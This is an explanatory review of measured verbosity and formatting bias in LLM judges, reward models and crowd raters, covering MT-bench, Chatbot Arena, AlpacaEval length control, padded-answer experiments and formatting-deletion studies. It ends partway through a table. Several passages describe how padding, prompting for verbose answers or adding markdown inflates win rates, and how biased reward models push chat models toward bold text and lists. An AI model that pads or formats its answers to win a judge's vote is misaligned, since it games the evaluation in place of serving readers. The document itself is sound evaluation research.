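# Verbosity and formatting bias in LLM judges and crowd raters: what has been measured

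## How answers are compared, and what counts as bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer of two answers when the extra length adds nothing of value. Formatting bias is a preference for bold text, headings, lists and other markdown (plain-text marks that a chat window displays as formatting) when the content is the same. Researchers study both because many rankings of chat models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, are based on thousands of judgments about which of two answers is better. Each judgment may come from another language model, called an LLM judge, or from a crowd rater, an untrained person who is paid or who votes for free on a public website. Both tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and researchers disagree about how much of that preference is justified.

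### Judges and voters

The usual method for LLM judging comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They put a user's question and two answers, labelled A and B, into a fixed prompt and had the model write a short comparison followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt lists qualities to weigh, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. It also contains the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." These instructions can conflict because a more detailed answer usually has more words. A judge that picks the longer answer may be following the instruction to weigh detail while violating the one to ignore length.

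Judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. They counted every other result as a tie. In 2023, GPT-4, the OpenAI model that served as judge in most of the early studies, repeated its verdict after the swap in only 65% of cases on pairs of deliberately similar answers, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so in 24%. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no order effect in five newer judges. Swapping the order doesn't correct for length bias, because the longer answer is still longer in either position.

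Cost was the main reason to use an LLM judge. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post from the research group behind the best-known voting site, calls human preference the gold standard but "notoriously slow and expensive to collect". LLM judges became a respectable substitute because Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

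That figure leaves out ties. On MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of the first-turn votes in which neither side had called a tie, compared with 81% for pairs of humans. Counting ties lowers the numbers to 66% and 63%. Including pairs that were easy to judge also raised agreement, which ran from about 70% when two models were close in ability to nearly 100% when they were far apart. The six models in the test ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. These older results explain why LLM judges came into use, but they are poor evidence about how a present-day judge treats two good answers that differ mainly in length. Progress on the same questions has been modest. With ties counted, the best of the many set-ups that Soumik tried on MT-bench, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge that wrote out its reasoning and saw the answers in both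 orders, matched the human label in 71.0% of 400 comparisons.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the human counterpart, a site where visitors type any question and see answers from two anonymous models side by side. They can vote for one model, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until a winner emerges, and they learn the models' names only after voting. Voters get no list of criteria. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one grading scale. The site was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA.

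### From verdicts to ratings

The simplest summary of such verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model or an answer wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. The win rate depends on the opponents, so a model that happened to meet many weak ones would look better than it is. In Chiang and colleagues' data from January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 68% against an older version of GPT-4 and 90% against the much smaller Mistral 7B.

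The Bradley-Terry model, a form of logistic regression from 1952, deals with this by giving each model a single strength, written $\beta$, and predicting every contest from the difference between two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The model is easiest to follow in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because the odds of A beating B are $e^{\beta_A - \beta_B}$. GPT-4 Turbo's 68% win rate against the older GPT-4 is equivalent to odds of 2.1 to 1, and its 90% win rate against Mistral 7B is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the second odds by the first gives the prediction that the older GPT-4 should beat Mistral 7B at odds of about 4.2 to 1, or 81% of the time. The recorded win rate was 80%.

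Leaderboards stretch the strengths onto a friendlier scale. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of votes on Compar:IA, use the common convention

$$\text{Rating}_i = 1000 + \frac{400\,\beta_i}{\ln 10}$$

on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A gap of 100 points means 64%. The regression also accepts further variables, such as the difference in length between the two answers. Arena's *FAQ* gives this as one reason for choosing the method, and the site uses it for its style control.

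Once a regression includes length or formatting, its results come out as changes in odds, and these are easy to misread. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate that, with model identity and other formatting held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival has 19% higher odds of winning. (One standard deviation is a typical-sized difference between the two answers in a pair.) In an even contest the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 19% gives 1.19 to 1, and the probability is

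$$\frac{1.19}{1 + 1.19} \approx 0.543$$

so the answer's chance goes from 50% to about 54%. Someone who took the 19% for nineteen percentage points would overstate the effect more than fourfold. The shift is smaller still in a lopsided contest: an answer with an 80% chance of winning moves to a little under 83%. On the rating scale the same effect is worth about 30 points, which can still matter on a crowded leaderboard where neighbours sit close together.

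Experiments with judges often use another scale. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the feature minus the share in which it picks the answer without it, so it runs from −1 to +1. If ties count as half wins, a score of $b$ corresponds to a win rate of $(1 + b)/2$. A score of +0.40 is therefore a win rate of 70%, a far larger effect than the 54% above.

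### Three meanings of "bias"

To say that a judge "prefers" long answers means only that it picks them more often. Calling the preference a bias adds a claim, and the literature makes at least three different ones under the same word:

1. *Equal-content preference.* The rater picks the answer with the feature although both answers have the same content. Verbosity bias and formatting bias, as defined at the start, are of this kind.
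2. *Excess preference.* The judge picks the answer with the feature more often than human raters of the same answers do.
3. *Unsupported preference.* The rater picks the answer with the feature although an independent measure of quality gives it no advantage.

In an invented example, someone asks how to restart a home router without losing its settings. The first answer is "Switch it off at the wall, wait thirty seconds, and switch it on again. Don't press the pinhole button, which wipes the settings." The second answer has the same sentences in a bulleted list, with the warning in bold and repeated at the end. A judge compares the two answers 100 times and picks the second 90 times.

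The two versions have the same content, so an indifferent judge would call ties or split its picks evenly. Picking the formatted version 90 times out of 100 is therefore a strong equal-content preference. If 88 out of 100 people also pick that version, the judge's excess preference is only two points, which is negligible, and the judge performs well by that standard. An independent measure would be to give each version to 100 router owners and count how many still have their settings an hour later. If 92 do in both groups, the result supports neither the judge's preference nor that of the 88 people. If 97 do with the bold warning and 85 without it, the formatting helped and the judge was right to pick it.

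Suppose only 57 of the 100 people choose the dressed-up version, but the router count is still in its favour. The judge then has an excess preference of 33 points, yet it is a better guide than the people to which answer works. Correcting it to match the human rate would make it a worse guide.

Published studies switch between these meanings, sometimes within a few pages. Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as favouring longer answers that are less clear or less accurate, but they test for it by holding content equal. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, define it as preferring the longer of two equally good answers, but they measure it against human choices. They do so because they had in mind judges that replace paid annotators in training, and such a judge need only reproduce the annotators' choices, whether or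 not the longer answers are more helpful. Soumik starts from pairs with identical content, then uses human choices to decide whether the preference for markdown is bias or a real gain in readability. Two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Those four judges favoured markdown more than the annotators did, but the sample is very small, and as the router case shows, such a gap does not settle whether the preference is bias or a response to better readability.

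*PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and LLM evaluators on multilingual data, found that both slightly preferred longer answers, humans a little more than LLMs. The LLM judges therefore had no excess preference for length relative to humans, but both may still have had a verbosity bias.

### Why a correlation is not enough

The correlation between being the longer answer and winning is the easiest thing to compute from any set of verdicts. It establishes none of the three biases, because length is also correlated with qualities that a fair rater should reward.

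One of them is completeness. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to choose between them. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so judging by quality and judging by length alone would have favoured the same answer almost every time. To separate the effects of quality and length, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the best ones, and had 12 of the attorneys make 300 repeat judgements. Preference for the best answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that reversing the lengths flips only the part of the preference that goes with length, $L$, and leaves the rest, $Q$, unchanged. Then $50 + Q + L = 70.3$ and $50 + Q - L = 43.7$, so $L$ is 13.3 points and $Q$ is 7.0. On that assumption, about two thirds of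 the original advantage went with length. Yang and colleagues decline to call this length bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

Model strength can also confound the comparison. If better models write longer and more heavily formatted answers, those answers will win more often even among voters who care only about substance. On Compar:IA, a model's average use of bold, lists and headers correlates at 0.60 with its rating. Using a regression that also covers length and vocabulary, Zilinskas and colleagues found that each standard deviation increase in bold was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning when they ignored which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% higher odds when they took it into account. More than half of the apparent effect came from differences between models. The remaining 11.0% isn't a causal effect, because one model's answers also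 vary in correctness and completeness from question to question.

Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to the same three creative prompts. A single small model, Vicuna-7B, wrote all the answers, so differences between models could not explain the result. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the gap in length was large. They did not call this bias, because Vicuna's longer answers might also have been its better ones.

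### What each kind of study can show

Measuring equal-content preference requires counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that are meant to differ only in the feature under test. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out, however, that padding an answer may change its fluency or style even when it adds no information, so a judge may be reacting to clumsier or smoother prose instead of length. One safeguard is to include pairs in which the longer answer deserves to win. Soumik used 50 pairs that set an answer against a copy padded to about 2.8 times its length, where the right verdict is a tie, and 25 pairs in which the short version was a good answer cut off partway. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets only the truncated pairs right, while one that always picks the shorter answer gets both kinds wrong.

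Analyses of real votes are large and realistic, drawing on hundreds of thousands of questions from people who wanted an answer. They can show which features are associated with winning and how much a ranking changes when the regression includes those features. They cannot identify any of the three biases, because nobody varied the features while holding the content fixed. Zilinskas and colleagues themselves ask arenas to run that experiment.

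To measure excess preference, researchers need people and LLM judges to rate the same answers. This works even when natural answers differ in quality, because any real advantage of the longer answer is present for both kinds of rater. But the result depends on which people took part, and two graduate students, a paid crowd and a panel of attorneys may give different baselines.

Only a check against something other than preference can show that a preference is unsupported. An answer key works for a maths problem, but a suitable measure is harder to find for open-ended work. Yang and colleagues considered using court outcomes to test legal writing but rejected them, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side.

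## Experiments that lengthen an answer without improving it

### Repeating a list

With natural answers, researchers can't fully separate a preference for length from a preference for what the extra words contain. They can instead add text that contains no new information and check whether the verdict changes, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023 with their "repetitive list" attack.

The researchers started with 23 answers to MT-bench questions, each containing a numbered list. They asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding any information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original. An answer with five points now had ten, and the first five restated the last five. A judge compared the padded answer with the original, and the researchers counted a failure whenever it called the padded one better.

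Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

As a calibration, the researchers also gave the judges pairs of identical answers. The judges called a tie every time, so the high failure rates did not come from an inability to call ties. The control shows little else, because two identical texts are much easier to recognise as equal than a text and its padded copy. On its own, it also can't rule out an effect of position. In the separate test with similar answers, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, so a judge may treat identical answers alike and still favour a position once the wording differs.

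Twenty-three answers are enough to show that GPT-4 failed less often than the other two judges. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true failure rates compatible with the data, is 73% to 98% for both Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and 2% to 27% for GPT-4. But the sample is too small to show how resistant GPT-4 was, because two failures in 23 are compatible with both a true failure rate of 3%, which would hardly matter on a leaderboard, and one of 20%, which would.

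The test may also count a preference for better prose as a failure, because GPT-4 wrote all the added lists and the padded answers may have opened with text that was better written than the originals. The failure rate does not separate ties from votes for the original, so readers cannot tell from the 8.7% whether GPT-4 penalized the repetition or ignored it.

GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did not simply reward a higher word count when tested with a cruder form of repetition. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) had the model compare its ordinary answers with versions that repeated each answer three times. The repeated versions won less than half the time. Answers that the model wrote when instructed to fill them with broad, unrelated details lost by a wide margin.

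### Telling a model to write more or less

A developer who wants to climb a leaderboard can ask the model for longer answers instead of repeating lists. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such a request affects a model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

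The researchers ran each of six models three times, once with no extra instruction, once with "Answer with as much detail as possible", and once with a request for the shortest answer that still contained everything the question needed. They then recalculated every win rate with length control, a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

The table gives the win rates in percent, in the order concise, standard, verbose. Each odds ratio, calculated from those win rates, is a model's odds of winning under the verbose instruction divided by its odds under the concise one.

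| Model | Win rates | Odds ratio | Length-controlled win rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 6.1 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 | 1.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 2.1 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 2.9 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 3.2 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 1.8 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 | 1.5 |
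| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 6.8 | 1.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo is compared with its own standard answers, so its standard win rate is 50% by definition. Adding one sentence to the prompt lowered that rate to 22.9% when it asked for concise answers and raised it to 64.3% when it asked for verbose ones. The concise GPT-4 Turbo scored below the verbose versions of Mixtral, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, although it easily beats all three when every model answers normally.

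Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise divided its odds of winning by 3.4, while asking it to be verbose multiplied them by only 1.8. Extra length may bring diminishing returns, since GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers were already 80% longer than those of the June 2023 GPT-4.

With length control, the concise GPT-4 Turbo again ranked above every other model. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalised standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. The correction removed the whole difference between concise and verbose answers for Mixtral, most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, about 40% of it (on the log-odds scale) for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and none of it for Alpaca.

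The remaining difference is hard to interpret. The regression may have removed too little of the effect of length, or the concise answers may have been worse because they left out something useful. These aren't counterfactual pairs, because a model prompted to give as much detail as possible will usually include facts that a concise answer omits. The experiment measures how far someone can move a model's score by changing its prompt, which Dubois and colleagues call length gameability. They want it to be low partly because people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, not prompts. That is a good reason to distrust the uncorrected win rates, even if every extra sentence was useful.

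Some researchers avoid the problem by limiting length in advance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. One answer was always wrong, so a tendency to side with the wordier debater would have produced errors. To counter verbosity bias in their LLM judges, the researchers capped each argument at 150 words and the whole debate at 900. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer while the judge questioned it. Its arguments could run to 300 words each, so that judges read about the same amount of text in both conditions.

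Khan and colleagues also tested two argument lengths on human judges, in a trial with 32 questions and 578 judgements. Short arguments ran to 80–110 words and long ones to 300–350. Across all their trials with GPT-4 debaters, which also varied the prompts and the method of selecting arguments, judges picked the right answer in 86% to 92% of debates without judge questions. The extra length therefore probably made little difference to accuracy. In a survey shortly before the trial, 9 of 16 judges said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and 6 said that length made no difference. Together, these results suggest that people can find longer text easier to judge without judging it more accurately. The trial can't show whether people side with the longer argument, because both debaters had the same word limit.

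### Length and information

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge marked down answers full of unrelated detail, but in Dubois and colleagues' experiment it strongly favoured answers with as much detail as possible. The instruction and the judge model were similar in both experiments, so the results probably differ because of what the added words contained.

Hu and colleagues built an account of win rates on this distinction. They divide the quality of an answer, as a judge perceives it, into two parts. *Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. For an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ and a judge $e$, they write

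$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

where $Q$ is quality, $D$ is desirability and $H$ is information mass. They define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts the answer. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory that is higher when less of the answer is predictable from the question. Repeating a text adds no information, so on this account the tripled answers had the same information mass as the originals and lost because of lower desirability.

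To test the effect of desirability, the researchers kept information mass roughly constant. They told GPT-4 Turbo to write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or padded with irrelevant material, and all of these lost heavily to its ordinary answers. Telling it to reason logically raised the win rate above 50%. To test the effect of information mass, they asked for either a concise or a detailed answer and gave no instructions that would affect desirability. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, the ordinary ones beat the concise ones, and conditional entropy followed the same order. Since entropy also rose with word count, they concluded that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

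Next they combined the two parts in one prompt, requesting a "richly detailed" answer whose every part was relevant and logical. On AlpacaEval, this prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%. Dubois and colleagues' plain request for detail had produced 64.3% with the same model and instructions. The six-point difference fits the idea that relevance and logic add something beyond detail, although nobody tested the two prompts in the same experiment. Across six sets of questions, the combined prompt raised four models' average win rates by 16 to 23 points. Llama 3 70B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers rose from about 38% to about 60%.

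Hu and colleagues' explanation of why judges reward length is plausible but loose. The formula adds a probability to an entropy without weighting either, so it cannot show how much of a 20-point gain came from information. Any result that information mass does not explain can also be attributed to desirability. For example, they attribute the failure of the tripled answers to a loss of consistency, but three copies of a text do not contradict one another, and a reader would more likely find them annoying.

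Entropy is an imperfect measure of information here because it does not depend on usefulness. In the earlier router example, a sentence on the history of Wi-Fi could add as much entropy as the warning not to press the pinhole button. The experiment with concise and detailed answers also changed length and information together, so it can't show which of them the judge rewarded. Separating the two would require pairs of answers with the same number of words but different amounts of information.

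If Hu and colleagues are right, however, much of what people call length bias is a preference for answers with more information, not verbosity bias in the sense of preferring the longer of two answers with the same content. That preference may still be unjustified if readers have no use for the additional information. Hu and colleagues tested their decomposition with LLM judges, so their results show what such judges reward but not whether the extra detail helps readers.

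### Padded answers and the judges of 2025

Soumik tested padding on a newer set of judges between April and June 2025. For each of the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model, wrote a base answer and an expanded version that was meant to elaborate without introducing new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. In the 25 truncation pairs, the full answers averaged 485 words and the cut ones 182.

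Each judge worked with several prompts. The plain prompt required only a verdict with reasons. The second required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The third added scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, with each comparison run in both orders. A positive expansion score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

| Judge | Expansion score, plain prompt | Step by step | Step by step with scores | Truncation pairs right, plain prompt |
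|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, the scores correspond to the longer answer winning between 44% (Claude) and 72% (Llama) of the time. Soumik claims in the introduction that all five judges preferred the *shorter* answer, which contradicts these results. The claim appears to be left over from an earlier analysis that scored answers by their position in the prompt. The figures in the table are based on actual length and are the ones to use.

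Soumik interprets the scores as showing two profiles, with classical verbosity bias in Llama and the two Gemini models and more sensitivity to quality in Claude and GPT-4o. The evidence is better for the first group. With 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a score can be as large as ±0.27. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro score clearly above zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and neither GPT-4o nor Claude differs reliably from zero. Claude's score of −0.12 is therefore poor evidence that it prefers shorter answers.

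Another flaw is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and counted a vote for the base answer as a vote for length, although the longer text was the original and not a padded version. Llama's score of +0.44 means that it chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. If it chose the longer answer in all 16 reversed pairs, its surplus in the 34 real expansions was only 6, a score of +0.18. The same worst case gives +0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In this sample, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore still prefer the real expansions in the worst case, but the size of that preference is uncertain. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, even the direction depends on how it voted on the reversed pairs.

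All five judges did well on the truncation pairs. For Claude and GPT-4o, this shows that a general preference for short answers did not cause their low expansion scores. The result is less informative for Llama and the Gemini models, because a bias toward longer answers would have produced the same verdicts. Testing whether those judges recognize quality or simply favor length would require pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

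The prompt affected the results more than the division into two profiles suggests. GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26 when prompted to reason step by step, and all five judges favoured the longer answer under the full scoring prompt. Scoring on completeness and depth, which padding can imitate, may be one reason for the full prompt's effect, but the step-by-step prompt did not list these criteria and still moved GPT-4o almost as far. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may lead a judge to treat the longer answer as more thorough.

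The prompt with scores also raised several judges' agreement with human labels. On MT-bench, Claude's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, while both judges' preference for padded answers increased. GPT-4o's agreement barely changed, from 65.0% to 65.7%, despite a large change in its expansion score, so a stronger preference for length doesn't by itself produce closer agreement. Still, someone who chose a prompt only for its agreement with human labels could end up with a more verbosity-biased judge without knowing it.

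### A near-zero correlation on MT-bench

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a larger and more recent audit, reached a far more reassuring result. It tested 21 judges from nine providers, the newest judge released in March 2026, on pairs of MT-bench answers shown in both orders. For each judge, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to +1, between the difference in length and the verdict. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 18 of the 21 were below 0.005.

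Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, and they recommend that people who validate judges with standard pairwise prompts stop treating verbosity bias as a main concern. They note that they used only one prompt and one measure of length, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared in general. They also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several newer models. These reservations are sensible, but a more basic reason for doubt is that the correlations are lower than even a perfectly fair judge should produce.

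MT-bench contains natural answers by models of very different ability, and the better models tended to write more. In *INSPECTORRAGET*, a paper about a tool for inspecting evaluations, Fadnis, Patel and colleagues (2024) examined the human and GPT-4 verdicts that Zheng and colleagues had released and found answer length "strongly correlated with win-rate" for both kinds of rater. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually wrote the longer answer and won, while LLaMA and Alpaca rarely did and usually lost. A judge that ignored length and recognised GPT-4's answers as better than LLaMA's would therefore still show a clear positive correlation between length and winning. For that correlation to be zero, the judge would have to penalise length by just enough to cancel the better models' advantage, and it is hard to believe that 21 judges from nine providers all do so.

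Norman and colleagues' own agreement figures point the same way. Leaving out human ties, their judges matched the human label in 79% to 85% of comparisons. Suppose, since the exact share isn't known, that people chose the longer answer in 70% of these, and take a judge with 84% agreement. If its disagreements are spread evenly, it chooses the longer answer in

$$0.70 \times 0.84 + 0.30 \times 0.16 \approx 0.64$$

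of the comparisons. That would normally give a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, at least twenty times the highest value in the audit. Even if every disagreement were a case in which people chose the longer answer and the judge the shorter one, the judge would still choose the longer answer 54% of the time.

All five of Soumik's judges are also among the 21 in the audit. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for padded answers in Soumik's experiment, yet its correlation in the audit is 0.0011, one of the lowest. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests measure different things, but a judge that favours padding should also favour longer answers on a benchmark where they tend to be better.

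The values are suspiciously small even for judges whose verdicts are unrelated to length. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move a correlation about 0.015 to 0.02 away from zero, depending on whether the two orders count as separate observations. Only about a quarter of such values should fall below 0.005, but 18 of the 21 do. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so the 21 values aren't independent, but the clustering suggests that something in the calculation pushes them towards zero.

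One possible cause of the small correlations in the audit is the way the software handles the two orders in which each pair is shown. Suppose answer A has 300 words, answer B has 100, and the judge always picks the longer one. When A comes first, the first answer is 200 words longer and wins, which gives (+200, +1). When B comes first, the first answer is 200 words shorter and loses, which gives (−200, −1). Both observations correctly link length to winning. But if the software calculates the length difference once and reuses it after the swap, the values are (+200, +1) and (+200, −1), which cancel. The same happens with any judge that picks the same answer in both orders, so only pairs whose verdict changed after the swap would contribute to the correlation, leaving small residual values like those in the audit. Reversing the length difference but translating the verdict back to the original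 order has the same effect.

This is an inference from the published numbers. Norman and colleagues define their measure correctly, and nothing in their description shows that the software contains either mistake. They plan to release the code and the individual verdicts on publication, and two tests would then show whether it does. Running the calculation on an artificial judge that always picks the longer answer should give a result far above zero. Running it on the human labels should give a clearly positive value, as Fadnis and colleagues' finding implies.

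Until someone does this, the near-zero figures are weak evidence about GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other recent models in the audit. Even a corrected correlation would mix verbosity bias with the longer answers' real advantages. Testing these judges for verbosity bias alone requires padded pairs like Soumik's, with the 16 reversed pairs replaced and enough pairs in total to narrow the margin of error.

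## Experiments that change only the formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length. Making an answer longer requires adding words, but a researcher can delete the asterisks that mark bold text without changing any words. If a judge prefers the version with the asterisks, extra information can't be the reason.

### Deleting one feature at a time

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built pairs of answers that differed in only one of six features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They had small open models such as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B answer questions from Chatbot Arena, picked out answers that contained one of the features, and made a copy of each with that feature deleted. They collected 200 pairs for each feature and had a judge choose between the original and the copy. A judge with no preference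 for the feature would choose the original 50% of the time.

Besides GPT-4 Turbo, they tested several reward models. Developers train a reward model on past preferences to score answers, then use the scores to train chat models. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the feature.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
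| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |

With 200 pairs the margin of error is at most 7 points, so most of these differences are real. GPT-4 Turbo favoured all four features. ArmoRM strongly favoured bold, was roughly indifferent to lists and emojis, and favoured answers without links. FsfairX chose the answer without emojis about as often as GPT-4 Turbo chose the one with them. All three reward models started from Llama 3 8B, so the differences between them come from later training. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers trained further to remove several known biases, not including formatting. Its preference for bold was weaker than FsfairX's, and its preference for lists was stronger.

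GPT-4 Turbo called a tie on 19% of the bold pairs and 53% of the list pairs. It chose the stripped copy on only 1% of the bold pairs, 2.5% of the list pairs, and none of the emoji or link pairs. It chose the copy with lists on the other 44.5% of list pairs, so counting each tie as half a win gives lists a win rate of 71%, but the published rate is 75.75%. One of the figures must be wrong, though GPT-4 Turbo clearly favours lists under either rate.

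The reward models' win rates can overstate the effect of formatting. Their scores are decimal numbers, which almost never tie, so even the smallest difference counts as a win. ArmoRM's 98% win rate means that bold text nearly always raised its score, but the increase may have been tiny.

Some of the deletions changed more than the formatting. Readers can use a link to check a claim, so a judge that prefers the answer with the link may be rewarding content. Removing the markers from a list can leave a string of disjointed fragments, and a judge may then prefer the original because the edit damaged the copy. Removing bold text comes closest to changing only the formatting, but Zhang and colleagues used only answers in which a model had added the bold text unprompted, so the result does not show how a judge would react to bold text that serves no purpose. They also don't report the judge's prompt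 or whether they swapped the order of the answers. If the originals always came first, a preference for the first position could have raised GPT-4 Turbo's figures.

### Human votes and GPT-4's verdicts

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the same features in existing preference data, including about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval. In both, the winning answers were longer and more often contained bold text and lists, as they also do in the French votes on Compar:IA. The preference was usually stronger in GPT-4's verdicts, and only those showed a preference for emojis and links. The human voters' winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, a difference of 20%. For GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a difference of 36%.

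This does not establish that GPT-4 has a stronger preference than the voters, because they rated different answers. The voters compared more than 70 models on their own questions. GPT-4 compared 258 models with a GPT-4 baseline on AlpacaEval's fixed instructions. If the answers in one collection differ more in length, the gap will be larger there even if the raters have identical preferences.

In a third collection, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the labels too, but it scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The winning answers were only 13% longer than the losing ones, a smaller gap than in the human votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring specific qualities weakened the bias. They may be right, but in Soumik's experiments, asking judges for separate scores made most of them favour padded answers more. The choice of criteria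 therefore probably matters, and the answers being compared may matter too.

A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with a training set that had no pairs favouring lists, then added some equal to 0.7% of its size. The resulting model's win rate for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the win rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%. They then trained a chat model using a reward model biased towards both features. The share of the chat model's answers containing bold text rose from under 1% to 27%, and the share containing lists rose from 27% to 56%.

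### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik compared whole styles instead of deleting one feature. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in markdown and in plain prose for 50 questions, ten on each of five topics, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. Neither version is degraded by having a feature removed, which avoids one weakness of Zhang and colleagues' list pairs, but the wording can differ as well as the formatting.

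Positive scores in the table mean that the judge preferred markdown.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Facts | Instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
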